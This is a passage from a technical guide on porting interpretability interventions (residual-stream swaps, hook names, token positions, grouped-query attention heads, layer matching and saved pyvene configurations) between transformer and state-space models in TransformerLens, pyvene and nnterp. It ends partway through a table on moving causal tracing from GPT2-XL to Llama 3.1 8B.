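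On post-norm models such as OLMo 2 and BERT, these names return $r$, the residual after attention. In both models $r$ is the input to the MLP, but it can't be the input to attention, because the model computes it only after the attention layer has finished. Changing `hook_attn_in` on such a model cannot alter the queries or keys of the same block, so an unchanged prediction gives no information about attention in that block.

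The other exception concerns DeepSeek V2, V3 and R1, whose attention layers compress keys and values. A matrix first reduces the normalised vector $h$ to a much shorter vector $c$, and the layer computes the keys and values of every head from it:

$$c = W_{\text{down}}\,h, \qquad k = W_K\,N(c), \qquad v = W_V\,N(c)$$

DeepSeek V3 compresses the hidden state $h$ (7,168 numbers) into a vector $c$ (512 numbers). All 128 heads compute their keys and values from $c$, except for a small part of the key that carries position information. Replacing $c$ therefore changes the keys and values together in every head, and no tensor in the model is the input of the keys alone. Custom code could compute $c$ twice and use one copy for the keys and the other for the values, but this adds a step that the original model doesn't have.

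TransformerLens does not define the separate input hooks for these models, but it does provide hooks along the compressed path, so researchers can still change $c$ itself. TransformerLens also has no separate query, key and value hooks for OpenELM, a model family from Apple, but for a different reason. The number of heads in OpenELM varies from layer to layer, so the adapter runs the original attention code as a whole. A later version of the software could add these hooks by splitting OpenELM's single fused projection, as TransformerLens does for GPT-2.

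### `attn.hook_out` in the TransformerLens documentation

A page in the TransformerLens documentation for `TransformerBridge` maps older hook names to new ones and recommends the new names for new code. It lists `attn.hook_out` as the replacement for both `hook_attn_out` and `hook_resid_mid`. In GPT-2, `hook_attn_out` is $a$ and `hook_resid_mid` is $r = x + a$, so a single hook cannot replace both.

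The code has the correct mapping. The alias table in the reference documentation, which comes directly from the code, maps `hook_attn_out` to `attn.hook_out` and `hook_resid_mid` to `ln2.hook_in`, the input of the normalisation before the MLP. The May and June 2026 editions give the same mapping. A script that keeps the old names therefore reads the right tensors, but researchers who update a script by hand and trust the page risk reading the wrong ones.

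Suppose such a researcher wants to swap the residual after attention in block 5 at the country token, with the subscripts S and I for Spain and Italy. The intended swap and the actual one are

$$r_S \leftarrow x_I + a_I \qquad \text{and} \qquad r_S \leftarrow x_S + a_I$$

The actual swap leaves out $x_I - x_S$, the whole difference between the two countries in the residual stream before block 5, including the difference between the tokens themselves. The probability of " Rome" would probably rise much less than it should, so the researcher could easily conclude that the country's identity has already moved to another position by block 5.

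Changing $r$ takes more care than reading it, because Hugging Face's code for GPT-2 uses $r$ twice, as the input to the normalisation and again in the sum $r + m$. If a hook on `ln2.hook_in` returns a new tensor, the change reaches the MLP, but the sum still contains the old $r$ unless TransformerLens passes the change on elsewhere. If the hook modifies the existing tensor in place, both uses change, so two functions that look equivalent can carry out different interventions. It is more reliable to set the attention output to $r_I - x_S$ at the country token, because the block then adds $x_S$ back and obtains $r_I$ for both uses.

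The same documentation page has two more mismatches. It pairs `attn.hook_in` with the older `hook_attn_in`, although only `attn.hook_in` is the normalised vector. It also lists `hook_mlp_in` as the older name for two tensors of different widths, 768 and 3,072 numbers per token in GPT-2 small. This second mismatch is less dangerous than confusing $a$ with $r$, because a script is more likely to stop with an error when the widths differ.

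### `mlp_output` in pyvene's T5 tutorial

pyvene's built-in mapping for GPT-2 links `mlp_output` to the MLP module, whose output is $m$. The tutorial by Wu also shows how to add a model that pyvene does not cover, using a version of T5, a Google model with an encoder that processes the input text and a decoder that writes the answer. The new entries are:

```python
"mlp_output": ("encoder.block[%s].layer[1]", CONST_OUTPUT_HOOK),
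"attention_input": ("encoder.block[%s].layer[0]", CONST_OUTPUT_HOOK),
```

Each encoder block in T5 contains two layers, with self-attention at index 0 and the feed-forward part, or MLP, at index 1. In Hugging Face's code, each layer appears to include its own normalisation and to return the sum of its result and the incoming stream. If so, the output of `layer[1]` is $r + m$, where $r$ is the stream entering the layer and $m$ is the MLP's result. This sum is the output of the whole block.

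The tutorial then sets `mlp_output` to zero in the first block, at position 3 of "The capital of Spain is". Zeroing a true MLP output would remove $m$ and leave $r$, but with the mapping above, it would erase the entire residual stream at that position, including the token's own vector. A large effect on the output would therefore be weak evidence about the MLP. The MLP calculation is in the submodule `DenseReluDense`, whose output matches the name better.

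The entry for `attention_input` has a more obvious error, since it attaches an output hook to the attention layer. By the same reasoning, it returns $x + a$, the residual after attention. According to a comment, the code defines only the block output "for simplicity", which fits the `mlp_output` entry but not this one. The example dates from early 2024 and is meant to show the format of a mapping, but people copy this kind of code when they add a model, and both entries run without raising an error.

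The same caution applies to BLOOM, a multilingual model. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components package*, BLOOM's attention layer and MLP both take the residual stream as an extra argument. Hugging Face's code adds the stream inside these modules, so the attention module should output $x + a$. "Residual after attention" would therefore correctly describe the output of `attn`.

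### Hook points that receive no tensor

A hook can exist under a given name without the model passing a tensor through it. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.benchmarks.hook_registration module* describes hook points such as `hook_attn_in` that are present on every attention layer but receive values only when the user turns on a setting. The hooks inside a gated MLP like Llama's run only in TransformerLens' compatibility mode with processed weights. In the default mode, the library treats the MLP as a single unit and runs only the hooks at its input and output.

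If a researcher tries to zero a Llama neuron at `mlp.hook_post` in the default mode, the hook function never runs, so the output stays exactly the same. The output would also stay the same if the neuron played no part in the prediction. When an intervention leaves every logit exactly unchanged, the hook may therefore not have run.

### Experts in place of one MLP

In a mixture-of-experts layer, many smaller networks replace the single MLP, and a router picks a few of these experts for each token:

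$$m = \sum_{e \in T(h)} g_e(h)\, E_e(h)$$

Here $h$ is the layer's input, $T(h)$ the set of chosen experts, $E_e$ one expert, and $g_e$ the weight that the router gives it. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters has 128 experts per layer and uses eight for each token. TransformerLens defines `mlp.hook_pre` and `mlp.hook_post` for ordinary MLPs, gated MLPs and mixture-of-experts layers, but they hold different quantities (biases omitted, with $\sigma$ for the non-linear function):

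| Model | `mlp.hook_pre` | `mlp.hook_post` |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | $W_{\text{in}}h$ | $\sigma(W_{\text{in}}h)$ |
| Llama | $W_{\text{gate}}h$ | $\sigma(W_{\text{gate}}h) \odot W_{\text{up}}h$ |
| Mixtral (mixture of experts) | $h$, the layer's input | $m$, the layer's output |

In GPT-2 and Llama, setting entry 500 of `mlp.hook_post` to zero switches off one neuron. In Mixtral, the same line of code zeroes dimension 500 of the whole layer's output. Replacing all of `mlp.hook_pre` also has different effects in GPT-2 and Llama, because Llama multiplies the result by $W_{\text{up}}h$, which still comes from the base run.

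For a mixture-of-experts layer, a library can offer the layer's input, its output and the router's scores. Swapping $m$ works as it does in GPT-2, since $y = r + m$ still holds. Experiments on single neurons have no direct counterpart, because each neuron belongs to an expert that may not run for a given token. Hugging Face's code for several of these families, including Mixtral and Qwen3, also stores the weights of all the experts in joint tensors, so a single expert has no separate module to attach a hook to. Swaps earlier in the block may also change which experts the router chooses.

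### State-space and recurrent models

A Mamba block has one layer, the mixer, instead of a transformer block's two, so its equation is $y = x + \mathrm{Mixer}(N(x))$. TransformerLens keeps the names `hook_resid_pre` and `hook_resid_post` for $x$ and $y$ and adds `hook_mixer_in` and `hook_mixer_out`. The Spain and Italy swap after block 5 therefore has an equivalent in Mamba, but a swap of keys does not.

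For Mamba-2, TransformerLens can calculate a substitute for attention weights. The mixer is mathematically equivalent to a form of attention with the matrix

$$M = L \odot (C B^{\top})$$

where $B$ determines what each token writes into the running state, $C$ what each token reads from it, and $L$ how much of the state has faded between the two positions. Entry $(i, j)$ of $M$ gives the weight of position $j$ for position $i$. Unlike attention weights in a transformer, the entries can be negative, and the rows need not sum to 1. TransformerLens works out $M$ afterwards from saved activations, so a researcher can compare it with an attention pattern but can't overwrite it during the run.

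Some recent models mix both types of layer. In IBM's Granite hybrids, the Mamba layers have no attention, so a scan of attention outputs across all layers has gaps at those layers. In Qwen3.5, some layers use ordinary attention and others use linear attention, which also works through a running state. Every Qwen3.5 layer therefore has an "attention output", but the calculation that produces it differs between the two types of layer.

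Older recurrent networks call the same module once for each token, and a normal PyTorch hook runs at every call. pyvene's hooks count the calls, so a user can pick a time step. An example by Wu pairs step 6 of the source with step 3 of the base in a small recurrent network. The state at a step summarises all the text so far, and that text can affect later steps only through the state. Replacing the state is therefore closer to replacing a transformer's residual stream at every earlier position than to replacing it at one position.

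### Several residual streams

In TransformerLens, `hook_out` and `hook_resid_post` are aliases for the same activation in GPT-2, but they differ in models that use AltUp (alternating updates), one of the designs with several residual streams. An AltUp model has a stack of vectors at each position, one of which is active in a given layer. `hook_out` contains the whole stack, while `hook_resid_post` contains only the active vector.

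A researcher can swap either the active stream or the whole stack, but only swapping the whole stack replaces all the information at a position. If the researcher swaps just the active stream at " Spain", the other streams still carry information about Spain, and later layers can use it. Even a swap before the first block might fail to turn the base run into the source run. The points for several streams that Lin mentions in interp-engine make this choice visible, but the researcher still has to decide which tensor corresponds to the single stream in the original experiment.

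### Giving each component an equation

A component's definition should include its equation as well as its name. For the residual after attention, a usable definition is "$r = x + \mathrm{Attn}(N_1(x))$ in block 5, replaced both in the input of the MLP and in the sum $r + m$". The definition needs to specify both places because a hook may change only one of them. With the equation, a researcher can find the tensor in a library that names it differently and check its values, since $r - x$ must equal the attention output.

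The equation also shows when a component has no counterpart in another model. The definition above applies unchanged to Llama, and for OLMo 2 it becomes $r = x + N_1(\mathrm{Attn}(x))$. Pythia has no such $r$, so the researcher has to choose another quantity, such as the block's input $x$ or its output $y$. Swapping that quantity is a new experiment, and a difference from the GPT-2 result may come from the choice of quantity.

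## Specifying token positions, attention heads and layers across models

The equation $r = x + \mathrm{Attn}(N_1(x))$ in block 5 identifies a tensor with one vector for every token in the prompt. The Spain and Italy experiment changes only the vector at the country token, so its definition must also specify a position. Other experiments must specify an attention head or a few dimensions of the vector. Scripts usually give these as numbers, and most of the same numbers will run without error on another model even when they refer to something else there.

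### Units and locations in pyvene

In pyvene, the `unit` is the axis along which an intervention selects part of an activation, and `unit_locations` gives the indices on that axis. A separate argument, `subspaces`, selects numbers within the chosen vectors. The tutorial by Wu includes these cases:

| Setting | What the intervention acts on |
|---|---|
| `unit="pos"`, location 3 | The vector at token position 3 |
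| `unit="h.pos"`, location (3, 3) | Head 3 at token position 3 |
| `unit="t"`, location 3 | The state of a recurrent network at step 3 |
| `subspaces=[10, 11, 12]` | Three numbers of the selected vector |

The default unit in pyvene is `pos`, and if the user gives no locations, pyvene passes on the whole tensor. The user can give separate locations for the source and the base, which is necessary when the country is at a different index in each prompt. The saved configuration includes the unit but not the locations, because the user supplies those for each run.

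The meaning of a location also depends on the tensor's layout. To collect attention weights from GPT-2 small, Wu leaves the unit at its default, token position, and passes the numbers 0 to 11. The model's twelve heads appear to be on the axis that holds token positions in other activations, so these numbers would select heads.

### Location 3 with and without a start token

Many models expect a special start token before the text. It moves every other token up by one:

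| Index | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a start token | The | capital | of | **Spain** | is | |
| With a start token | (start) | The | capital | **of** | Spain | is |

Suppose a researcher moves a swap at location 3 from GPT-2, without a start token, to a Llama model, whose tokenizer adds one. The swap now overwrites the vector at " of". In a causal model, the vector at position $p$ after block $\ell$ depends only on the tokens up to $p$:

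$$h_p^{\ell} = f_{\ell}(t_0, t_1, \dots, t_p)$$

The Spain and Italy prompts are identical through " of", so the saved vector equals the one it replaces, and the swap changes nothing at any layer. The researcher might conclude from this null result that Llama does not keep the country in the residual stream at the country's own token. The swap before the first block reveals the mistake, because at the right position it would make the base run identical to the source run.

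The opposite mistake, using Llama's index in GPT-2, is harder to spot. Location 4 is " Spain" in Llama, but in GPT-2 without a start token it is the final token, " is". A swap there has no effect before the first block and its full effect after the last one, so the researcher would find a real effect with the wrong pattern across layers.

Counting from one causes the same confusion. In a code comment, Wu and colleagues call location 3 the "3rd token", but elsewhere in the paper they call it the fourth token, "Italy". They also call location 1, "language", both the first and the second token. Wu's tutorial shows that pyvene counts from zero and that GPT-2 receives no start token, because zeroing location 3 in one example gives the same output as zeroing index 3 of a five-position mask in another. A reader who took "3rd token" literally would choose " of" and get the null result even in GPT-2.

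The libraries have different defaults for the start token. According to *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module*, TransformerLens adds one whenever it tokenizes text for a forward pass, even if the model was not trained with one, unless the tokenizer already adds it. The option that controls this, `prepend_bos`, has no effect in `generate()`, where the tokenizer's default applies. In GPT-2, " Spain" is therefore at index 4 in a forward pass and at index 3 during generation. In pyvene's examples, the user calls the Hugging Face tokenizer directly, which gives index 3. nnterp should also give 3, since it runs the Hugging Face model through NNsight.

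A faithful TransformerLens port of a pyvene experiment that intervenes at token position 3 keeps that position and passes `prepend_bos=False`. Otherwise, TransformerLens adds a start token, and changing the position from 3 to 4 corrects only the index. The start token also changes the model's calculation, because attention heads tend to attend to position 0 when they have no information to bring in from other tokens. TransformerLens adds the start token for this reason. GPT-2 also adds a different position vector to each shifted token.

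Scripts that tokenize a phrase separately to measure its length can introduce another off-by-one error. By default, TransformerLens adds a start token to the phrase too, which makes the count one too high. The tokenizers of OLMo and Apertus also append an end token to the prompt. TransformerLens removes it, but a script that uses the tokenizer's output directly will find the end token at the last position instead of " is".

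### Tokenizers, padding and chat templates

Tokenizers split words differently. To corrupt the subject of "The Space Needle is in downtown", Wu and colleagues add noise at positions 0 to 3 in GPT2-XL, whose tokenizer splits " Needle" into " Need" and "le". With a tokenizer that kept " Needle" whole, position 3 would be " is", and the same code would also corrupt a word outside the subject. Spaces and capitals also matter, since "hello", " hello" and "Hello" are three different tokens. Joining two pieces of text can change how the tokenizer splits them, so it is safest to print the tokens of the finished prompt.

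Fixed token positions are safe if every prompt has the same structure and length. Wu and colleagues studied gender in Pythia-6.9B with the template "[name] walked because [he/she]", using 47 typically male and 10 typically female names. They give the template's length as four tokens, which implies that each name is a single token. Another model's tokenizer may split some of the 57 names, so a researcher has to filter the list again before reusing the positions.

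The predicted word may also be split into several tokens, so in nnterp Dumas tracks the first token of each possible answer, both with and without a leading space. For "Lyon" these could be " Lyo" and "Ly".

When prompts of different lengths run in one batch, the shorter ones need padding. For example, "The capital of the United Kingdom is" has seven tokens in GPT-2, so the five-token Spain prompt needs two padding tokens if both run together:

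| Padding of the Spain prompt | " Spain" | " is" | Token at index −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 4 | " is" |
| Right | 3 | 4 | Padding |
| Left | 5 | 6 | " is" |

Right padding keeps the country token at the same index but breaks code that reads the prediction from the last position. Left padding keeps the final token in the last position but shifts tokens by an amount that depends on prompt length. In a batch of length $L$, a token at index $p$ in a prompt of length $n$ moves to $p + L - n$. TransformerLens always pads on the left for batched generation, but a forward pass uses the tokenizer's padding side unless the user chooses one. Some models also have no padding token. Hugging Face tells users of Llama 2 to add one and resize the token embeddings to match. Batching only prompts of equal length avoids all of these problems.

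A chat template, the fixed text placed around each message in an instruction-tuned model's input, can shift positions much further. It adds markers before the user's text and the model's reply, and sometimes a system message at the start. The country token then has a much higher index, and the last token is part of the template. Many templates already contain a start token, so tokenizing the formatted text with default settings can add a second.

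TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence* tells developers to check each model's own tokenizer file for start tokens, end tokens, padding and templates instead of copying these settings from a related model. Because the settings can differ between related models, Llama 3.1 8B and its instruction-tuned version can share an adapter but still need different token positions.

### Positions defined by role

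A definition can avoid these shifts by giving the position's role in the prompt, such as "the last token of the country's name", and leaving the index to code. Hugging Face's fast tokenizers record which characters each token covers, so the code can start from the text:

```python
text = "The capital of Spain is"
last_char = text.index("Spain") + len("Spain") - 1
tokens = tokenizer(text, return_tensors="pt")
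p = tokens.char_to_token(last_char)     # GPT-2: 3, Llama: 4
```

The index is correct only if the model runs on these same tokens. If the script passes `text` to TransformerLens instead, the library tokenizes it again and may add a start token. The TransformerLens function `get_token_position` searches for a token and raises an error if it isn't there. The search word must be a single token, and the function returns the first match by default. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a researcher who wants the second " John" has to request the last match.

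When a name has several tokens, the usual choice is the last one, because in a causal model it is the only position in the name that can have information from the whole name. This information takes some layers to arrive, however. If the source country is the United Kingdom, the vector at " Kingdom" before the first block represents only that word, so swapping it in at " Spain" turns the base prompt into "The capital of Kingdom is". In GPT-2, this swap also moves the position vector for index 5 to index 3. A swap can introduce the whole country only after an attention layer has brought in information from " United".

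A country name that is one token in GPT-2 and two in another model can show a different pattern across the early layers of each, even if both models recall capitals in the same way. The simplest solution is to use only countries whose names are a single token in every tokenizer compared. Researchers who need multi-token names can report them separately.

### Key heads that serve several query heads

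The sharing of key heads in Llama 3.1 8B is called grouped-query attention, and it saves memory when the model generates text. Each key head, with its value head, serves four query heads, so query head $q$ uses key head $\lfloor q/4 \rfloor$. The weight that it gives to position $j$ from position $i$ is

$$A^{q}_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{Q^{q}_i \cdot K^{\lfloor q/4 \rfloor}_j}{\sqrt{128}}\right)$$

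where $Q$ and $K$ are the queries and keys, with 128 numbers per head.

If an experiment replaces the key vector of key head 2 at the country token in one layer with the one from the Italy run, it overwrites 128 numbers that query heads 8, 9, 10 and 11 all use. At " Spain" and " is", each of these query heads then gives the country token a different weight, and because the weights sum to 1, the weights on the other tokens change too. The value vectors still come from the Spain run, so the heads still bring in information about Spain, but in different amounts. At each of the two positions, 512 of the 4,096 numbers that go into the layer's output projection can change. In GPT-2 small, the same swap affects only head 2, which supplies 64 of 768 numbers.

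A key head index that is too high causes an error, but a lower one can select the wrong key without causing an error. Key head 7 exists in both GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. In GPT-2 it serves query head 7, but in Llama 3.1 8B it serves query heads 28 to 31, while query head 7 uses key head 1. The effect of swapping a key head can also vary within a model family. According to Hugging Face's *Llama 2*, only the 70B model of that generation uses grouped-query attention. Swapping one key head therefore affects one query head in Llama 2 7B and eight in the 70B model, which has 64 query heads and eight key heads.

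In Llama, four query heads share each key head, so a larger effect from a key swap may only mean that the swap changed more heads. Swapping a head's query or output avoids this problem because each of the 32 query heads has its own. Researchers can also change the key for query head 9 alone by intervening after the code has copied each key head for the four query heads that share it. However, query head 9 would then use a different key from the other three heads in its group, which never happens in the normal model.

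Researchers who want a Llama head to compare with head 7 of GPT-2 need to find it by what it does, because Trott's comparison of training runs gives good reason not to match heads by index. For the name movers, they could rank Llama's heads by how strongly they attend from the final position to the correct name, then swap the outputs of the highest-ranked heads on new prompts.

### Matching layers by index, depth or effect

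GPT-2 small has 12 blocks and Llama 3.1 8B has 32, so block 5 is halfway through GPT-2 but less than a fifth of the way through Llama. Matching layers by their fraction of the total depth is more sensible, but there are several ways to calculate it:

| Rule | Calculation for Llama | Matching block |
|---|---|---|
| Same index | 5 | 5 |
| Index divided by number of blocks | $5/12 \times 32 = 13.3$ | 13 |
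| Index divided by last index | $5/11 \times 31 = 14.1$ | 14 |
| Share of blocks completed | $6/12 \times 32 = 16$ blocks | 15 |

A paper that reports a result "at 50% depth" should therefore also give the block number. The three depth rules differ by only two blocks here, but the difference could matter if the swap's effect falls quickly between blocks 13 and 15.

The size of a group of layers also has to scale with the model's depth. To reproduce the GPT2-XL factual recall experiment, Wu and colleagues restored MLP and attention activations in windows of ten layers, about a fifth of the model's 48. Ten layers are nearly a third of Llama 3.1 8B, so the equivalent window would be about seven. Their code also shortens the window at the edges, to five layers around the first layer and six around the last, which makes effects there look smaller. The code assumes 48 layers by default, so this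 value has to be changed for models of a different depth.

Depth is a poor guide for matching layers across models when the layers differ in type. Hugging Face describes the MiniMax model as having 80 layers, with one layer of ordinary softmax attention after every seven layers of "lightning attention", a linear variant. Counting from zero, blocks 7, 15, 23 and so on up to 79 therefore have ordinary attention. At half depth, block 39 has ordinary attention and block 40 doesn't. This difference matters little when swapping the residual stream but a great deal when swapping attention weights. For hybrid models, TransformerLens puts the weights of only the attention layers into one tensor, so entry 2 of that tensor could be layer 23 in a model with MiniMax's layout. The function `composition_layer_indices()` returns the original layer numbers.

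Researchers can also match layers by measured effect. They run the swap after every block $\ell$ in both models and scale the result, so that 0 means no change and 1 means the source run's probability of " Rome":

$$E(\ell) = \frac{P_{\text{swap}}(\ell) - P_{\text{base}}}{P_{\text{source}} - P_{\text{base}}}$$

They could then compare the blocks where $E$ first falls below 0.5 at the country token. This works even if one model passes on the country's identity much earlier than the other. But the comparison assumes that the swap works in both models, so it can't also be evidence of that. Choosing the layer on one set of prompts and testing it on another, as the study of Qwen3-4B, Gemma and SmolLM3 did, prevents the search from inflating the result. Matching blocks by $E$ is the best method for most transfers, because depth alone gives little reason to expect two blocks to have the same function.

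### The offset in Hugging Face's hidden states

Hugging Face models can return the residual stream at every layer in a list called `hidden_states`. The first entry is the stream before the first block, so the output of block $i$ is `hidden_states[i+1]`. GPT-2 small has 12 blocks and returns 13 entries. The forum thread *Embeddings from llama2* shows 33 entries for a Llama 2 model, which is consistent with 32 blocks.

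If a script saves `hidden_states[5]` from the Italy run and writes it to the output of block 5, the patched vector lacks block 5's contribution. The probability of " Rome" will probably still rise, so the mistake is easy to miss.

The last entry needs particular care. In the thread *Last layer hidden state*, a GPT-2 user asks whether the model saves it before or after the final normalisation. Hugging Face warns that some models process the last state before returning it. In its code for GPT-2 and Llama, the last entry comes after the final normalisation. For GPT-2 small this gives

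$$\texttt{hidden\_states[12]} = N_{\text{final}}(\text{output of block 11})$$

TransformerLens's debugging page matches `hidden_states[i+1]` to `blocks.{i}.hook_resid_post` without making an exception for the last block. A developer who follows it could see a mismatch at block 11 and look for a bug in an adapter that works correctly. Applying the unembedding directly to the last entry shows which version a model returns:

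```python
out = model(**tokens, output_hidden_states=True)
same = torch.allclose(model.lm_head(out.hidden_states[-1]),
                      out.logits, atol=1e-4)
```

If `same` is true, the entry is already normalised. The test doesn't work for models such as Gemma 2, which transform the logits again afterwards.

Writing a normalised vector back to the last block's output makes the model normalise it twice. Doing this at " is" can change every logit, but doing it at the country token doesn't affect the prediction because no later attention layer uses that vector. Reading the last block's output with a hook avoids the double normalisation.

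### Neurons and directions

The code by Wu and colleagues that changes dimensions 10, 11 and 12 of GPT-2's MLP output will run on Llama, but there is no reason to expect the three numbers to have the same role there. The order of neurons in an MLP is arbitrary. If $P$ is a matrix that reorders them, then

$$W_{\text{out}}P^{\top}\,\sigma(P\,W_{\text{in}}h) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}h)$$

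so the same function can have its neurons in any order. Two training runs that start from different random weights have no reason to arrive at the same one. The residual stream has a similar freedom. In a Llama model, it is possible to rotate all the vectors in the stream and adjust the weights to compensate, without changing any prediction.

When two models have the same dimensions, an intervention built for one can run on the other without an error, even if it isn't valid there. Wu's tutorial loads vectors intended to make Llama 2 7B Chat's answers more honest and adds them to the outputs of the model's attention layers. Llama 3.1 8B also has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so the file would load and the code would run. But Meta trained the two models separately, so the vectors' directions would have no known meaning in the newer model. Directions are more likely to match between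 a base model and its fine-tuned version, because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, but this still needs a test.

For a separately trained model, researchers have to learn the direction again. One method is distributed alignment search, which trains an intervention to find it. In the one-dimensional form that Wu and colleagues apply to the capitals example, the direction is a vector $r$ of length 1, and the intervention swaps only the part of the activation along it:

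$$h_{\text{base}} \leftarrow h_{\text{base}} + (r \cdot h_{\text{source}} - r \cdot h_{\text{base}})\, r$$

Training adjusts the direction $r$ until the model answers " Rome" to the Spain prompt. The direction has 768 numbers in GPT-2 small and 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B, and training must find all 4,096 from Llama's own activations. The researcher can use the same number of dimensions to intervene on, prompt pairs, target answers and training loss for both models. In the gender experiment, Wu and colleagues trained a separate direction at every layer and token position, and a researcher would have to train the whole set again for another model.

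A trained direction is weaker evidence than a plain swap, because it is optimized to produce the desired answer. Llama's wider vectors also allow more possible directions. A researcher should therefore check that a direction trained on Spain and Italy also works for countries outside the training data before treating it as the counterpart of the one in GPT-2.

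## Intervention definitions that can be saved and shared

Other researchers can test a trained direction on new countries only if they have the vector and know exactly where to apply it. Most researchers share this information as a script. With pyvene, they can also save part of it as data in a file.

### Interventions as code and as data

When an intervention is written as code, a reader has to read through the program to find out what it changes. In the nnterp version of the Spain and Italy swap, the block number appears in three places, and the position `p` comes from another part of the script. The pyvene entry `{"layer": 5, "component": "block_output"}` gives the block number once, in the `layer` field, so a program can read the block numbers from a hundred such entries or change 5 to 13 in all of them.

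An intervention stored as data is limited to the operations a library already has. By contrast, a trace in NNsight can contain an ordinary `if` statement, for example to change a late block only when an earlier activation is below some threshold. pyvene accepts Python functions for unusual operations, but according to Wu, users can save and load an intervention if it is one of the library's built-in types.

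Custom types cause a further problem because pyvene's printed configuration identifies a type by the name of its Python class. Wu's tutorial defines two different classes called `MultiplierIntervention`. One multiplies an activation by 99, and the other by a number that the user chooses. A recipient could not determine from the class name alone which calculation to run.

### The fields of a pyvene configuration

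The tutorial prints the configuration of an intervention that sets the MLP output to zero in the first four blocks of GPT-2. Each block has its own entry, and some settings apply to all four. The main fields are:

| Field | Value in the printout | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `layer` | 0, 1, 2 or 3 | The block, counting from zero |
| `component` | `mlp_output` | The activation to change |
| `unit` | `pos` | The axis of the unit location, here token position |
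| `max_number_of_units` | 1 | The number of units, such as token positions |
| `intervention_types` | `VanillaIntervention` | The operation, here overwriting |
| `low_rank_dimension` | null | The number of dimensions in a trained subspace |
| `subspace_partition` | null | Boundaries that divide the vector into parts |
| `group_key` | null | Entries with the same key share a source input |
| `intervention_link_key` | null | Entries with the same key share trained weights |
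| `source_representation` | `PLACEHOLDER` | The replacement value |
| `mode` | `parallel` | Whether the interventions act together or in sequence |

The component can be one of pyvene's standard names or a path to a module. Standard names are safer in a shared file because a path can depend on how the user loaded the model. For example, the path to the input of the attention dropout in block 10 of GPT-2 is `h[10].attn.attn_dropout.input` if pyvene's helper loads the model, but it starts with `transformer.h[10]` if NNsight loads it. In the tutorial, both paths give the same numbers.

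`max_number_of_units` does not reliably record how many positions an experiment changed. In another example, Wu adds a random vector at four token positions and leaves this field at its default of 1.

A subspace partition divides a vector into numbered ranges. With `[[0, 128], [128, 256]]`, part 0 contains dimensions 0 to 127 and part 1 contains dimensions 128 to 255. The user picks a part when running the model, so the configuration contains the boundaries but not the choice.

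Grouping is most useful when an experiment has many interventions. Wu's example is path patching, which measures the effect of one component while holding others at their normal values. The example changes the output of an attention head in block 4 of GPT-2 and restores 15 other outputs, namely that block's MLP output and every later attention and MLP output. The change has group key 0 and the restorations have group key 1, so the user supplies two source prompts instead of 16. The configuration does not include the two prompts or the head number.

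The `mode` field sets how several interventions combine. Wu's parallel example uses the Spain prompt as the base and replaces two of its vectors after block 3, one with the vector at " language" in "The language of Spain is" and the other with the vector at " Italy" in "The capital of Italy is". If the model combines them, it should behave as if the prompt were about the language of Italy. " Italian" becomes the fourth most likely next word, with a probability of 3.4%.

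The serial example has the same aim but changes one run after another. It first puts the " language" vector into the Italy run after block 3. It then takes the vector at the final position of that altered run, after block 10, and puts it into the Spain run. " Italian" is again fourth, at 3.6%. The two experiments give similar results but test different things. In the parallel version, the base model combines the two pieces of information, while the serial version transfers a result that the source run has already computed. The user supplies the order of the runs (`source_0->source_1`, then `source_1->base`) as part of the locations for each run, so the saved mode alone does not identify the experiment.

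### Saving, uploading and loading

Calling `save()` writes the configuration to a folder, with separate binary files for values such as trained weights. If the user adds `save_to_hf_hub=True`, pyvene also uploads the folder to Hugging Face. Wu shares the honesty vectors for Llama 2 7B Chat this way. The upload is about 0.14 MB, while the model is more than 13 GB in 16-bit precision.

Another researcher can then load the interventions with one call, but has to pass in the model:

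```python
pv_model = pv.IntervenableModel.load(
    "zhengxuanzenwu/intervenable_honest_llama2_chat_7B", model)
```

In the tutorial, the model gives the same answer to a question about insomnia with the downloaded vectors as it did before the upload. This is a useful check of the upload, but it covers only one question. The loading script also has to specify the Llama checkpoint and its precision.

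Default values can make a saved intervention hard to interpret. In one example, Wu specifies only that the intervention should write zeros. The name of the resulting file shows that pyvene chose block 0, `block_output` and one token position by default. A researcher who sets these fields explicitly does not rely on the defaults staying the same in later versions of pyvene.

Stanford NLP, the group that publishes pyvene, advertises interventions that users can save and share. For the four-block example, however, the printed configuration would not be enough to repeat the experiment:

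- The unit location, position 3, is an argument that the user passes when running the model.
- The prompt and the tokenizer are in the surrounding script.
- `model_type` is `None`, and there is no field for the exact version of the weights.
- No field specifies the metric or how to calculate it.
- The replacement value is only a placeholder, so zeros and average activations would look the same in the printout.

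pyvene can store the actual replacement values in a binary file, as it does for the honesty vectors. The other missing items need a separate record. Wu acknowledges that users still need the source data and suggests uploading it as a Hugging Face dataset, which could later be linked to the configuration.

### Moving causal tracing from GPT2-XL to Llama

The script that Wu and colleagues used to reproduce causal tracing shows how much of an experiment stays outside the configuration. The original experiment, by Meng and colleagues in 2022, looks for the activations that help GPT2-XL recall a fact. The script has four steps:

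1. Run "The Space Needle is in downtown" normally and save its activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the vectors of tokens 0 to 3, which make up "The Space Needle", before the first block.
3. In the noisy run, restore activations at one token position to their saved values.
4. Record the probability of the correct next token.

The script repeats this for three components, 48 blocks and seven positions, a total of 1,008 combinations. It restores block outputs one block at a time and uses the ten-block window for the other two components.

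The printed script uses only one prompt, and Wu and colleagues give no numerical measure of how closely their maps match the original figure. The result is good evidence that pyvene can carry out the procedure, but only weak evidence that the pattern holds for other facts.

The printed script also has a bug. The main loop expects the configuration function to return two values, the configuration and the number of restored blocks, but the function returns only the configuration. The code therefore stops before the first run. A corrected version, with the number of blocks as a required argument, is:

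```python
def tracing_config(block, component, width, n_blocks):
    first = max(0, block - width // 2)
    end = min(n_blocks, block + (width + 1) // 2)   # end is excluded
    restored = [{"layer": i, "component": component}
                for i in range(first, end)]
    types = [pv.NoiseIntervention] + [pv.VanillaIntervention] * len(restored)
    config = pv.IntervenableConfig(
        [{"component": "block_input"}] + restored, types)
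    return config, len(restored)
```

To run the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, a researcher has to change these values:

| Value | GPT2-XL script | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
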